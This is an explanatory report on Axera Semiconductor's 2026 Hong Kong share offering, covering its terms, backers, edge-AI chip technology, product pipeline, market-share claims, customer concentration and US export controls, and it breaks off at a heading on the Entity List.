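# Axera Semiconductor's $379 million Hong Kong share offering

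## What was offered, by whom and when?

Axera Semiconductor is a Chinese company that designs chips for running artificial intelligence (AI) models in cameras, cars and small computers. It pays other firms to manufacture them. Its shares began trading on the Main Board of the Hong Kong Stock Exchange on 10 February 2026, under the stock code 600. In the accompanying initial public offering, Axera sold 104,915,200 new shares at HK$28.20 each. The sale raised HK$2,958.6 million, or about US$379 million according to Clifford Chance (2026), the law firm that advised the banks on the deal.

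An initial public offering is a company's first sale of shares to the general public. Before it, the shares belong to founders, employees and funds that bought them in private deals, and an owner who wants to sell has to find a buyer privately. For the offering, the company publishes a prospectus, a legal document that describes its business, accounts, risks and the terms of the sale. Investors apply for shares, the company allots them, and from the first day of trading anyone with a brokerage account can buy or sell them. The company is paid only for the shares it issues. In later trades, investors pay each other, so changes in the share price don't directly affect Axera's cash.

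Axera offered H shares, which are shares in a company incorporated in mainland China that are listed and traded in Hong Kong. Buyers pay for them in Hong Kong dollars, but Axera keeps its accounts in renminbi (RMB), so reports on the deal use both currencies. Every buyer in the offering paid the offer price of HK$28.20 per share, before small fees. The shares trade in lots of 100, so the smallest possible application cost HK$2,820 plus a 1% brokerage charge and three very small levies, for a total of HK$2,848.44, according to the Hong Kong financial news site Finet (2026).

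### The company, its founder and its backers

Qiu Xiaoxin, Axera's chair, founded the company after more than twenty years in the chip industry. She studied automation at Tsinghua University in Beijing and earned a doctorate in electrical engineering at the University of Southern California in 1996. According to Axera Semiconductor's *2025 Annual Report*, she then worked on mobile networks at AT&T Labs and spent about fifteen years at the American chip company Broadcom, where she became a vice president, first in wireless communications and later in connected devices. After two years at Wistron NeWeb, a Taiwanese maker of telecommunications equipment, she became chief technology officer of Unisoc, a Chinese chip designer, and left in May 2019. She was Axera's chief executive until April 2024. Her successor, Sun Weifeng, had headed sales and technical service at HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design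 arm.

Axera's business began in 2019, but the company whose shares trade in Hong Kong was established on 20 April 2020. The group's first operating company, Beijing Axera Technology, dates from 30 May 2019, the month in which Qiu left Unisoc, and is now wholly owned by the listed company. China Daily's *Ningbo welcomes first listed company of 2026* (2026) gives the founding date as May 2019, which is correct for Beijing Axera but not for the listed company. Qiu's official biography also lists her as chief executive of "our Company" from May 2019, when only Beijing Axera existed.

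The parent company was first called Shanghai Zhiaixin Semiconductor Technology. It has since been called Axera Semiconductor (Shanghai) and Axera Semiconductor (Ningbo), after the port city south of Shanghai where it now has its main office. In October 2023 the group bought control of Zhejiang Huatu, a technology company founded in 2014. Most of the patents, software and licences on Axera's books came with that purchase. On 8 March 2024 the parent changed from a limited liability company into a joint stock company. It had to do this before listing because, under Chinese law, only a joint stock company has share capital that an exchange can list.

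Qiming Venture Partners' *Chinese Edge AI Chip Leader Axera Lists on Hong Kong Stock Exchange* (2026) describes Qiming, a Chinese venture capital firm, as Axera's first investor. Qiming led a funding round in early 2020 and invested again in the next two. Finet (2026) names other backers, including the internet group Tencent, an investment arm of the delivery company Meituan, the start-up investor Legend Star, and Yu Renrong, the founder and chairman of the image sensor maker OmniVision. The last private round, in May 2025, valued Axera at more than RMB10.6 billion.

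The largest holders on that list are not its most famous names. In March 2026, just after the offering, the Weihao family of investment funds held 12.71% of the company, the fund Wuhu Kuangyun held 5.28%, and Qiming's funds held 5.15%. Qiming says it was the second-largest institutional investor before the offering, which is hard to reconcile with Wuhu Kuangyun's slightly larger holding. Local government also has an indirect stake, through a fund controlled by Ningbo's state asset regulator that owns 35% of one Weihao fund and about 41% of another. Two of the board's non-executive directors come from investment managers in Ningbo and Chongqing.

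Qiu controls the votes on 18.66% of the shares, more than anyone else. Partnerships hold most of those shares, 14.77% of the company, on behalf of employees. The vehicle for her personal shareholding has about 3.9%.

### From the hearing to the first trade

Axera was preparing to list by mid-2025. It spent RMB20.6 million on listing costs in the first half of that year, and in June its early investors agreed to give up certain special rights once the company listed. Axera filed its application confidentially, so the public learned little until the exchange had nearly finished reviewing it.

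Before a company can list in Hong Kong, a committee of the exchange examines its application at a hearing. Finet (2026) reported that Axera passed the hearing on 25 January 2026. That day the company also published its post-hearing document, a nearly finished prospectus without the terms of the sale. Since 25 January was a Sunday, the committee probably met a few days earlier, and the reported date is probably when the result became public.

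Axera issued the prospectus on Friday 30 January and began taking applications the same day. According to the timetable carried by the financial data service etnet, applications closed at noon on Thursday 5 February, the company had until Monday 9 February to announce the results, and trading began on Tuesday 10 February, sixteen days after the first public news of the hearing.

China International Capital Corporation (CICC), Guotai Junan Capital and BOCOM International were the joint sponsors, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Represents Axera on its Hong Kong IPO* (2026). A sponsor investigates the company, guides it through the exchange's listing process and answers to the regulators for the quality of that work. Kirkland & Ellis advised Axera.

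Axera offered a small portion of the shares to the public in Hong Kong and a much larger portion to international investors, some of whom had promised to buy before the offering opened. It made no public offer in the United States and sold the shares only in offshore transactions under Regulation S, a rule that exempts such sales from registration with the US securities regulator.

### How much of the company was sold, and for how much

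The size of the offering is the number of shares multiplied by the offer price:

104,915,200 × HK$28.20 = HK$2,958.6 million

Multiplying the same price by the total number of shares gives the company's market value, or market capitalisation. The values below use the share count at listing from an announcement of 8 March by Axera Semiconductor (2026).

| | Number of shares | Part of the company | Value at HK$28.20 |
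|---|---|---|---|
| Existing shares, converted into H shares | 482,845,281 | 82.15% | HK$13,616.2 million |
| New shares sold in the offering | 104,915,200 | 17.85% | HK$2,958.6 million |
| Total | 587,760,481 | 100% | HK$16,574.8 million |

Investors therefore paid HK$2.96 billion for 17.85% of Axera, which valued the whole company at about HK$16.57 billion. Caproasia's *China AI Chipmaker Axera Semiconductor Hong Kong IPO Share Price Unchanged* (2026) gives this valuation as $2.1 billion. It assumes that every other share was worth the same as those sold in the offering.

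All 482.8 million existing shares, shown in the top row of the table, turned from unlisted domestic shares into H shares at the listing, but their owners did not sell any of them in the offering. The owners could sell them on the market later, once any restrictions had expired. Every share on sale in the offering was new, so all the money went to Axera, less the costs of the deal. In many public offerings, founders or early funds also sell part of their holdings and receive the money from those shares.

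The offering added nearly HK$3 billion to Axera's cash, but it diluted the existing owners by increasing the total number of shares. Qiming's funds held 30.3 million shares, which were 6.3% of the company before the offering and 5.15% after it, assuming the funds neither bought nor sold in between. On the same assumption, the block that Qiu controls shrank from about 22.8% to 18.66%.

Whether that was a good exchange depends on the price. At HK$28.20, the existing shares were worth HK$13.6 billion, or roughly RMB12 billion, compared with the valuation of a little over RMB10.6 billion in May 2025. The comparison is rough because Axera may have issued some shares between the two dates, but it suggests that the new investors paid moderately more per share than the last private investors.

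### What Axera kept

Buyers paid a total of HK$2,958.6 million at the offer price, which is the gross proceeds. Net proceeds are what Axera keeps after paying the underwriting banks, the lawyers and other offering costs. Reported net figures differ, mainly because Axera calculated them at different times.

In the prospectus, Axera estimated net proceeds of about HK$2.79 billion. It later put the figure at HK$2,803.6 million for the shares it issued on 10 February. On 7 March the underwriters used a small part of their over-allotment option, which let them require Axera to issue extra shares at the offer price. Axera issued another 1,176,100 shares on 11 March, according to its monthly filing with the exchange (Axera Semiconductor, 2026). It expected net proceeds of HK$31.28 million from them. This brought the total sold to 106,091,300 shares, or 18.01% of the company's shares after the extra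 issue, and the total net proceeds to HK$2,834.9 million.

Axera Semiconductor's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), published in August, gives final net proceeds of HK$2,843.7 million, a further increase of HK$8.8 million. The number of shares had not changed, so the most likely reason is that some costs were lower than estimated. Gross proceeds for all 106,091,300 shares were HK$2,991.8 million, which implies costs of about HK$148 million, or roughly 5% of what investors paid.

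According to the prospectus, Axera planned to spend 60% of the net proceeds on improving its existing technology platform and launching new products, 15% on research and development projects, 5% on expanding sales, 10% on investments or acquisitions, and 10% on working capital and general purposes.

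## What do Axera's chips do, and how do they work?

Axera's chips do inference, which means running a trained neural network on new data. Training means finding the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what it does. Engineers usually do this on large computers before a product goes on sale. A camera that looks for people in every frame does inference perhaps thirty times a second, for years.

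Most of Axera's products are systems-on-chip (SoCs). An SoC combines parts that would otherwise need several chips: general-purpose processors, a neural processing unit (NPU) for neural-network arithmetic, an image signal processor (ISP) that turns raw sensor readings into a usable picture, a video encoder, and connections to memory, sensors and networks. A camera maker buys the SoC and adds a lens, a sensor, memory and its own software.

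### One frame, from sensor to alert

A 4K security camera might film a street at night at 30 frames a second. Its sensor has about 8.3 million light-sensitive cells, each behind a red, green or blue filter, so each cell measures the brightness of only one colour. The image signal processor (ISP) estimates the other two colours at each point from the neighbouring cells. It also corrects the colour balance, reduces noise and adjusts the contrast so that a street lamp and a dark doorway are both visible.

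The finished picture then goes to both the NPU and the video encoder. The NPU, which usually gets a shrunken copy, runs a network that lists the objects it has found, with a position and a confidence score for each. A general processor compares the list with the owner's rules and sends an alert if, say, a person has entered a yard after closing time. The video encoder compresses the full picture, mostly by storing what has changed since earlier frames. This typically reduces colour video of this size from about 750 megabytes a second to about one.

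Because all of this happens inside the camera, the alert doesn't depend on a distant server, and the owner can keep the video at home.

### Seeing in the dark

The ISP's job is hardest at night. Photons arrive at random, so a cell that averages *N* photons per exposure is typically off by about √*N* in any one exposure. In daylight, a cell might average 10,000 photons and be off by 100, or 1%. In the dark, it might average 25 and be off by 5, or 20%, and the sensor's electronics add further errors. These errors make the picture grainy, with false specks of colour.

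A conventional ISP reduces the grain by averaging. The average of four neighbouring cells has half the noise of one cell, but averaging across the edge of a letter on a number plate blurs the edge. Averaging successive frames keeps still objects sharp but smears moving ones. Engineers therefore write rules for when to average and how strongly, and tune them by hand for each sensor. In very low light no setting works well, and many cameras stop recording colour and switch to infrared lamps.

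An AI-ISP uses a neural network for part of this work. The network usually learns from pairs of noisy and clean images until it can tell a faint edge from random grain better than a fixed rule can. Axera's version, Proton, uses the NPU for the calculations. Finet reports that the company describes Proton as the first AI-ISP sold at scale and says it processes images pixel by pixel in real time. Axera lists low-light noise reduction, colour restoration and dynamic range adjustment among the functions of its camera chips, which it sells as the "Night Vision" series.

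The network can't recover light that never reached the sensor. Where the readings hold almost no information, it fills in likely details based on its training images. That is fine for seeing that somebody is at the gate, but riskier if the police later want to read a number plate.

It also has to be fast. An AI chip's peak speed is usually measured in TOPS, or trillions of operations per second, at a stated number precision. CNX Software's *AXERA AX620A 4K AI SoC delivers up to 14.4 TOPS* describes an older Axera camera chip that peaks at 14.4 TOPS for 4-bit numbers and 3.6 for 8-bit numbers. The chip's Proton unit handles 4K video at 30 frames per second, which is about 249 million pixels per second. At the 8-bit peak, the NPU can perform about 14,500 operations per pixel, but these are shared between the network that detects people and other tasks.

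### Inside the NPU

Nearly all the arithmetic in a neural network consists of multiplying inputs by weights and adding the results to produce each output. A single layer may need millions of these sums. A general processor computes a few at a time, while an NPU has many small multipliers working in parallel.

Axera's NPU design, Neutron, has separate units for different jobs. Convolution units do the heavy multiplication, tensor units handle simpler steps such as adding two layers together, and data-movement units carry numbers between the chip and its main memory. Some versions also have units for sorting and rearranging data. Each core keeps the numbers it is using in a small memory of its own, because reading from the separate memory chips takes longer.

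Axera's *Neutron v3 Architecture* lists six convolution units, three tensor units and three data-movement units in the AX650's NPU, divided into three equal groups. A developer can run one network on all three groups or split them among several networks. For example, a camera could clean up its picture on one group and look for people on the other two. The developer must choose how many groups a network will use before converting it, and a network converted for two groups won't run on one.

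Axera reuses its Neutron NPU designs across product lines, so it doesn't have to design an NPU from scratch for each market. The AX615 camera chip and the M57 car chip both use the sixth version of Neutron, while the AX650 and the M76H, another car chip, use the third. The seventh version, in the AX8860, is a larger change. According to Axera's *Neutron v7 Architecture*, a network can run on up to four cores, which exchange results through shared memory on the chip.

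### Rounding the weights

After training, a network's weights are usually stored in 16 or 32 bits each. Engineers round them to fewer bits before inference, a step called quantisation, so that they take up less memory and need smaller multipliers.

Four bits can represent only 16 different values. A simple scheme uses the whole numbers from −7 to 7 and one shared step size, which is the largest weight divided by 7. If the largest of four weights is 0.70, the step is 0.10. The chip stores the whole numbers, and multiplying them by the step gives back approximate weights:

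| Original weight | Divided by 0.10 | Stored number | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| −0.33 | −3.3 | −3 | −0.30 | +0.03 |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.04 |

If all four inputs are 1, the original weights add up to 0.53 and the restored ones to 0.50, an error of almost 6%. With 8 bits, the same scheme uses whole numbers from −127 to 127 and a step of about 0.0055. The restored weights then add up to 0.529, an error of less than 0.2%.

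Now suppose the first weight is an outlier, 7.0 instead of 0.70. The 4-bit step grows to 1.0, so the other three weights round to zero. With 8 bits, they round to about −0.33, 0.11 and 0.06.

Some layers tolerate this loss of precision better than others. In a convolution, each output adds up many products, and the rounding errors partly cancel because some are positive and some negative. *Mixed Precision Compilation*, which the American company AMD wrote for its own NPUs, names attention, layer normalisation and softmax as operations that often lose accuracy at 8 bits. All three are standard parts of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Softmax uses an exponential function to turn scores into proportions, so an error of 0.5 in one score multiplies its share by about 1.65 before rescaling.

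Outliers are also common in transformers, both in the weights and in the values that pass between layers. Axera's *Accuracy Tuning Suggestions* includes a log from a vision model. After one normalisation step, 92% of the channels had peaks no more than an eighth as high as the layer's highest. With one step size for the whole layer, those channels use only a small part of the available range. Axera recommends SmoothQuant, a published method that evens out such values before rounding.

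Mixed precision is the compromise: a few bits where the network tolerates them and more where it doesn't.

### How the compiler assigns precision

Developers convert a trained network for Axera's chips with a compiler called Pulsar2, which simplifies the network, rounds its numbers, and divides the work among the units of the NPU. To choose the step sizes for the rounding, Pulsar2 runs the network on sample inputs, such as 32 photographs, and records the range of values in each layer. By default it covers the whole range. Other settings ignore rare extremes, which gives ordinary values finer steps but replaces the extremes with the nearest value still covered.

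A sample that is too small causes a similar problem, because values outside the recorded range get cut off. The *Quantization Accuracy Tuning Guide* from Horizon Robotics, another Chinese designer of driving chips, recommends adding more data in that case or setting the scale by hand.

Most layers in Axera's examples run at 8 bits. According to Axera's *Advanced Guide to Model Conversion*, developers can raise the precision to 16 bits, or to 32-bit floating point for some operations. They can do this for a single operation, all operations of one type, or a section of the network. If these settings conflict, the most specific one applies. Convolutions can't run in 32-bit floating point, but their outputs can use it.

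To find the layers that rounding distorts, Pulsar2 can compare each layer's output before and after rounding and print a similarity score, where 1 is a perfect match. In Axera's example with MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, one addition near the end scores 0.971 but the final output scores 0.9999, so a lower score at one layer doesn't always mean an inaccurate result. Apple's *Mixed-Precision Compression* describes a more systematic search for Apple's own tools. The search compresses one layer at a time in several ways, measures how much the network's output changes, and uses the scores to pick a precision for each layer.

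Axera treats a final similarity above 98% as roughly normal. It warns that this score is not the same as accuracy on real test images and that some loss is inevitable. It gives no typical figure for the loss, and tells customers to measure it by running the converted network on their own test data.

Converting a finished network is usually not enough to run it at 4 bits throughout. Axera's *QAT 4W4F support* describes simulating the rounding during training, so that the network learns weights that still work once rounded. A customer who wants the chip's highest advertised speed may therefore have to retrain the network.

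### What 72 TOPS means

Axera's main chip for local AI is the AX8850, part of the 8850 series. According to Finet, the prospectus rates that series at 72 trillion operations per second (TOPS) with 4-bit numbers. Published ratings vary a lot, partly because they use different precisions. M5Stack, a maker of small computer boards, rates its AX8850 card at 24 TOPS with 8-bit numbers, and CNX Software's *M5Stack LLM-8850 card* (2025) gives the same figure.

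The AX650N, which Axera's compiler treats as the same platform, has lower 8-bit ratings. In jas-hacks' *AX650N* (2024), a developer who had earlier reverse-engineered a rival NPU lists 72 TOPS at 4 bits and 18 at 8 bits, and remarks that halving the precision normally only doubles the speed. A fourfold gain is plausible, because an 8-bit multiplier can be built from four 4-bit ones. CNX Software's *Sipeed Maix4-HAT* (2025) gives only 43.2 and 10.8 TOPS for the AX650N on a board for the Raspberry Pi computer. Both numbers are 60% of the higher ratings, so the chip may be running at a lower clock speed on that board.

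None of these ratings is much use for predicting the speed of a language model. The first limit is memory. One billion weights take up:

- 2 GB at 16 bits each
- 1 GB at 8 bits
- 0.5 GB at 4 bits

Real models need somewhat more memory. Axera's *Qwen3 0.6B* converts a small language model from the Chinese company Alibaba to 8-bit weights. The model's 0.6 billion weights should fit in 0.6 GB, but the converted model takes up 1.2 GB in storage and slightly more when running. One reason is that the table that turns words into numbers stays at 16 bits and takes up about 0.3 GB by itself. The model also stores intermediate results for every word it has processed, so longer conversations need more memory.

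The second limit is how quickly the chip can read that memory. A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read essentially all the model's weights. M5Stack's card transfers 64 bits at a time, 4,266 million times a second, or about 34 GB a second. If a model has 7 billion weights of 4 bits each, the chip must read 3.5 GB per token, so it can't generate more than about ten tokens a second, however fast its multipliers are.

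Measured speeds are lower still. Axera's *Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-GPTQ-Int4* reports results for a model of about that size on the AX650, and M5Stack's *Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct* covers a smaller model that also accepts images. The table compares the published speeds with the maximum possible with memory running at 34 GB a second, assuming every board has memory as fast as M5Stack's card.

| Model | Bits per weight | Read per token | Limit set by memory | Measured speed |
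|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 7 GB | 4.9 tokens/s | 2.6 tokens/s |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 3.5 GB | 9.8 tokens/s | 4.8 tokens/s |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 4 | about 1 GB | about 34 tokens/s | about 11 tokens/s |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 8 | about 0.6 GB | about 57 tokens/s | 16.9 tokens/s |

Halving the bits in the 7-billion-weight model nearly doubled its speed, as one would expect if memory were the bottleneck. The multipliers were mostly idle. Each token takes about 14 billion operations, so 72 TOPS could in theory produce more than 5,000 tokens a second. That peak doesn't strictly apply, because these conversions combine 4-bit weights with 16-bit inputs, but even a sixteenth of it would allow about 320. The smaller models fall further short of the speeds that memory would allow, probably because the fixed overhead for each layer matters more when there is less data to read.

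These speeds come from Axera and from a company that sells boards with its chips, not from outside testers. At 4.8 tokens a second, a 200-word answer takes about a minute, which is slow for a conversation but fast enough for some background jobs.

Reading a prompt is quicker than writing an answer because the chip can process many tokens each time it reads the weights. In the example in Axera's *LLM Build (Compile)*, the AX650 read a 23-token prompt and began its answer in 0.17 seconds. Writing 23 tokens at that run's output speed would take about 1.5 seconds. Vision networks also reuse each weight many times across the picture, so peak TOPS is a better guide to their speed.

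Memory size also matters. The Sipeed board has 8 GB, with 2 GB set aside for the system, so the 7-billion-weight model fits at 4 bits per weight but not at 8. Using the host computer's memory wouldn't help much, because M5Stack's card connects to the host at roughly 1 GB a second, and reading the 4-bit model at that speed would take more than three seconds per token.

Chips for training in data centres need far more memory than chips for inference, because training stores the weights, the corrections to them, and running averages of those corrections, commonly about 16 bytes per weight in total. A model with one billion weights needs some 16 GB before it has processed any data, compared with 0.5 GB for inference at 4 bits. The corrections are often tiny, and coarse rounding would erase them, so even when Axera's tools simulate 4-bit arithmetic during training, they calculate the corrections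 in 32 bits. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip from 2022, reads its memory at about 3.35 terabytes a second, roughly a hundred times as fast as M5Stack's card. It draws up to 700 watts, and most cameras could not power or cool it. Companies link thousands of H100s to train one large model, which is work Axera's chips could not do.

### What is on sale and what is still in development

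A company can announce a chip long before anyone can buy it. In mid-2026, Axera Semiconductor had products at every stage from tape-out, when a finished design goes to the factory for its first production, to mass production. The first chips come back months after tape-out, and engineers check that they start up and run. Customers then receive samples to test and may place orders for mass production.

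| Product | Task | Status in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AX615 | Cameras, newest generation | On sale |
| AX620Q, AX630C | Cameras, previous generation | On sale |
| AX8850 | Local AI computers, accelerator cards, robots | On sale |
| Yuanxi cards | Running large AI models on a company's own premises | Launched, but the new chip behind them had only reached tape-out |
| M55H | Basic driver assistance | In mass production |
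| M57 | Basic driver assistance, next generation | In cars since March 2026 |
| M97 | Advanced driver assistance | Samples delivered to customers |
| M95 | Advanced driver assistance | First chips working in July 2026 |
| Cockpit chip, no name given | Running large AI models inside the car | Taped out |

Nearly all the chips Axera ships go into cameras. It shipped 86 million SoCs in 2025, only 630,000 of them for cars. The AX615 has a newer AI-ISP and video encoder than the other two camera chips. The AX630C can also run small language models, according to Axera's compiler documentation, so the categories of camera chips and local AI chips overlap.

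Axera shipped just over 21,000 chips in the 8850 series in 2023, the series' first year, and more than 100,000 in 2024, according to Finet, citing the prospectus. The AX8850 has eight general processor cores and can decode sixteen high-definition video streams at once, so one chip can analyse video from a whole set of older cameras. Axera also promotes the series as a way to add AI to existing equipment with a plug-in card. In 2026 it launched the AX Clawbox, a small computer that runs AI agents at home or in an office.

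The Yuanxi cards are meant for much larger models and longer documents. Axera says its products for local AI now range from tens of TOPS to more than a thousand, but for language models, the new cards' memory bandwidth will probably matter more than the maximum TOPS. The company has promised large memory capacity and high bandwidth, but its interim results give no figures for either.

The M55H and M57 are car chips for Level 2 assistance, in which the car can steer, brake and accelerate but the driver must keep watching the road. According to the prospectus, three car chips, the M55H, M57 and M76H, were already in commercial use by 23 January 2026. But the first production car with an M57 did not come out until March.

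The M97 is a far bigger chip, rated at more than 700 TOPS, but Axera doesn't give the numerical precision behind that figure, so it can't safely be compared directly with the AX8850's 72. Axera's annual report dates the tape-out to October 2025 in two places and to February 2026 in a third. October is almost certainly right, because the first chips came back from the factory in February. Axera sent out samples by the end of June, and several carmakers had begun to evaluate the chip, but Axera had not announced a production car that would use it.

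## How strong was Axera's position, and what could weaken it?

Axera told investors that in 2024 it was the world's largest supplier of "mid-to-high-end" visual on-device inference chips, which run neural networks inside cameras and similar devices. In *新股預覽*, a preview for the brokerage Everbright, Chan and Ng (陳 and 伍, 2026) treated this as ample proof that the products were competitive. But Axera was only fifth in the market for all visual on-device inference chips. According to Finet, it shipped 24.1% of the chips in the mid-to-high-end segment and 6.8% of those in the whole market.

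Both figures come from CIC, a Chinese consultancy. Companies that want to list in Hong Kong normally choose a consultancy and pay it to write an industry report. Axera Semiconductor's *Global Offering* lists such a report among the documents put on display with the prospectus, and Axera almost certainly paid for it. The numbers may still be right, but Axera could choose which segments to show investors.

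### The largest supplier of what?

Neither Finet nor Everbright's analysts explain where "mid-to-high-end" begins. The line could depend on price, speed, picture resolution or something else. The two percentages do limit how big the segment can be, though. Axera can't have shipped more chips in the segment than in the whole market, so if the segment is a fraction *s* of the market:

24.1% × *s* ≤ 6.8%, so *s* ≤ 28%

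At least 72% of the chips in the market therefore fall outside the segment that Axera leads. The share is higher if some of Axera's own chips also fall outside it.

In *爱芯元智 IPO 点评*, a note for the brokerage SDICSI, Wang (王, 2026) infers who the four larger suppliers are, apparently because the prospectus doesn't name them. The table shows those inferences and Wang's figures for edge inference in China, the market for chips that run AI models in local computers and accelerator cards.

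| Rank in 2024, by chips shipped | Visual on-device chips, worldwide | Edge inference chips, China |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | SigmaStar, 31% | HiSilicon (Huawei), 48.6% |
| 2 | Fullhan, 20% | Sophgo, 18.2% |
| 3 | Novatek, 12% | Axera, 12.2% |
| 4 | Ingenic, 9% | |
| 5 | Axera, 6.8% | |

If Wang is right, SigmaStar shipped about four and a half times as many chips as Axera. For Axera to have led the mid-to-high-end segment, no more than 22% of SigmaStar's chips can have counted as part of that segment. That is possible, but Axera's first place depends heavily on how CIC defined the segment.

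Axera's rivals make similar claims. In *業務*, the business chapter of a draft prospectus from March 2026, a company that is probably SigmaStar ranks itself first in the world in vision AI SoCs, with 26.7% of shipments in 2024 and 41.2% in security. In the *業務* chapter of another draft, from October 2025, a company that is probably Fullhan claims first place in "smart vision processing chips" by revenue, with 21.3%, and first place in the on-device part of that market by shipments. Both companies cite the consultancy Frost & Sullivan, which ranked each of them first in the world in camera chips for the same year, presumably using slightly different market definitions. In a third *業務* chapter, from August 2026, a company that may be Ingenic claims second place in chips for internet-connected cameras, by 2025 revenue.

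According to Wang, Axera's main camera SoCs sold for an average of about RMB7 in 2024, or roughly one US dollar. Either the "mid-to-high-end" segment includes inexpensive chips, or only a small part of Axera's output belongs to it.

Axera is tiny compared with the wider industry. Yang (杨, 2026), an analyst at the brokerage Guoyuan, cites CIC's estimate that on-device inference chips of all kinds brought in RMB291.6 billion worldwide in 2024. Axera's on-device revenue that year was RMB447 million, or 0.15% of the total. The total probably includes phone chips, which Axera doesn't make, so the small share reflects the breadth of CIC's category more than Axera's chances in cameras.

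### Third in local AI, second in cars

Axera's 12.2% share of the Chinese edge inference market represents about 100,000 chips, so CIC must have counted only about 820,000 nationwide. HiSilicon shipped about 400,000 of those.

Axera's third place by units may also represent a very small share of market revenue. Wang cites a CIC forecast of RMB60 billion for China's edge inference chips in 2025. Axera's edge revenue that year was RMB43.6 million, about 0.07% of the forecast. For both this percentage and Axera's unit share to be right, the average chip in this market would have to cost well over a hundred times as much as Axera's, which sold for about RMB185 in 2024. More likely, CIC counted different products in the unit share and the forecast.

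CIC ranked Axera second among domestic suppliers of smart-driving SoCs in China, by number of chips installed in 2024. The ranking excludes foreign suppliers such as Nvidia and Mobileye. Horizon Robotics was almost certainly first. Axera came second despite shipping only 85,000 car chips that year, about half as many as in 2023.

Counting chips also gives a basic driver-assistance chip the same weight as one that handles most of the driving. Axera's car business has grown a lot since then, to 630,000 chips in 2025, but those chips brought in only RMB48.2 million, or about RMB76 each. The much larger M97 could change that if a carmaker puts it into production.

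### Five customers

In 2025 Axera's five largest customers accounted for 70.9% of its revenue, down from 75.2% in 2024. The largest customer accounted for 25.6%, or RMB143.5 million, up from 23.9%.

Axera Semiconductor lists its dependence on a few large customers among its main risks. In response, it points to the growth of its newer businesses, cars and edge AI, whose combined share of revenue rose from 5.3% in 2024 to 16.4% in 2025. The customer figures partly support this response, since revenue from customers outside the top five grew by 39%, from RMB117 million to RMB163 million, while revenue from the top five grew by 12%. But the largest customer's purchases grew by 27%, so Axera became more dependent on that customer even though the top five's combined share of revenue fell.

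Losing its largest customer would hurt Axera's prospects more than its current results. At Axera's average gross margin of 21.6%, the RMB143.5 million of sales to that customer leaves about RMB31 million after the cost of the chips, which is small compared with the company's 2025 operating loss of RMB756 million. Axera spends about RMB600 million a year on research and development, and it can only recover that money by selling far more chips.

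A customer can't switch chips quickly, because its engineers have to convert their neural networks and rewrite software for the new chip. But camera makers often launch new models, and each launch gives a rival a chance to offer a lower price.

### Cheaper camera chips

Wang warns of a possible price war. Camera chips already looked weak before the offering. In the first nine months of 2025, Axera's on-device shipments fell 4% from a year earlier. The company attributed this to dropping some low-margin products outside its core business. Shipments of supporting chips, which sell for about RMB3, fell 14%, while shipments of the main camera SoCs rose 3%.

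The gross margin on Axera's on-device products fell from about 20% to 17%, even though the company dropped low-margin products, which should have raised the average. The average price of its main SoCs also fell, from about RMB9 to RMB8. Axera was probably cutting prices faster than its costs were falling.

The last quarter of 2025 looks worse. Subtracting Wang's nine-month figures from Axera's full-year results leaves about RMB233 million of on-device revenue from roughly 46 million chips, or about RMB5 per chip, compared with RMB6 in the first nine months. A larger share of cheap supporting chips could explain some or all of the drop.

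Axera is responding with better products. It has launched the AX615 for cameras and is expanding in cars and edge AI, where margins are higher. In the first nine months of 2025, gross margins were 49% in cars and 43% in edge AI. The two businesses produced about RMB16 million of Axera's RMB57 million gross profit from only 12% of its revenue, so the strategy makes sense. However, prices and margins were falling in these businesses too. Compared with the same months of 2024, the average price of a car chip fell from RMB79 to RMB63, and that of an edge chip fell from RMB192 to RMB176.

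### Other companies' factories

Axera has no factories, and its five largest suppliers accounted for 64.2% of its purchases in both 2024 and 2025. Purchases from the largest supplier doubled to RMB350.6 million, 29.9% of the total, while Axera's revenue grew only 19%.

That supplier may not be a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. Axera's suppliers also include sellers of software and ready-made circuit designs, and its spending on equipment and intangible assets rose from RMB46 million to RMB360 million in 2025.

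Axera Semiconductor says that its main suppliers have enough capacity, that it arranges alternative suppliers, and that it had no serious shortages, delays or quality problems in 2025. Alternatives are easier to arrange for packaging and testing than for making the chips. Each foundry has its own manufacturing process, so moving a chip to another one usually means redoing much of the physical design, buying new masks (the stencils that print the circuits) and testing everything again. This can easily take a year, so a second foundry is a good safeguard for the next chip but not much help if the foundry making the current one stops deliveries.

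### US limits on what a foundry may make

US export controls, as well as ordinary shortages, might stop a foundry from supplying Axera. Nearly all advanced chip factories use American equipment or software, and the United States claims the right to regulate what they make with it. The restrictions depend largely on a performance score, which for an AI chip is roughly its peak speed in trillions of operations per second (TOPS) multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. If the score reaches 4,800, a foundry using American technology generally needs a US licence to supply the chip to a Chinese company. The rules are less strict for chips not meant for data centres, and in some cases notifying the US government may be enough.

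| Chip | Peak speed | Bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AX8850 | 72 TOPS | 4 | 288 |
| AX8850 | 24 TOPS | 8 | 192 |
| M97, if Axera's figure is for 4 bits | over 700 TOPS | 4 | over 2,800 |
| M97, if Axera's figure is for 8 bits | over 700 TOPS | 8 | over 5,600 |

The AX8850 is far below the limit, and the camera chips are slower still. The M97 could be above or below it, depending on the undisclosed precision. The same may be true of the chip in the new Yuanxi cards. Some of the limits for data-centre chips start at a score of 1,600, if the chip has high enough performance for its area.

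In January 2025 the US Commerce Department told foundries to presume that any chip made with a 16-nanometre or finer process is a restricted AI chip, unless there is evidence that it isn't. For example, an approved packaging company can attest that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion, while a typical camera chip has far fewer than 30 billion. For most of Axera's products, the rule would probably mean extra paperwork and fewer packaging companies to choose from.

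It is unclear how much export controls affect Axera in practice. The annual report's discussion of suppliers doesn't name a foundry or manufacturing process. Its summary of eight principal risks covers supply interruptions but not export controls, although Axera warns that the summary is incomplete. A factory made the first M97 chips, so the controls didn't prevent a trial run, but mass production would need a much larger and longer commitment from the foundry.

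### The Entity List

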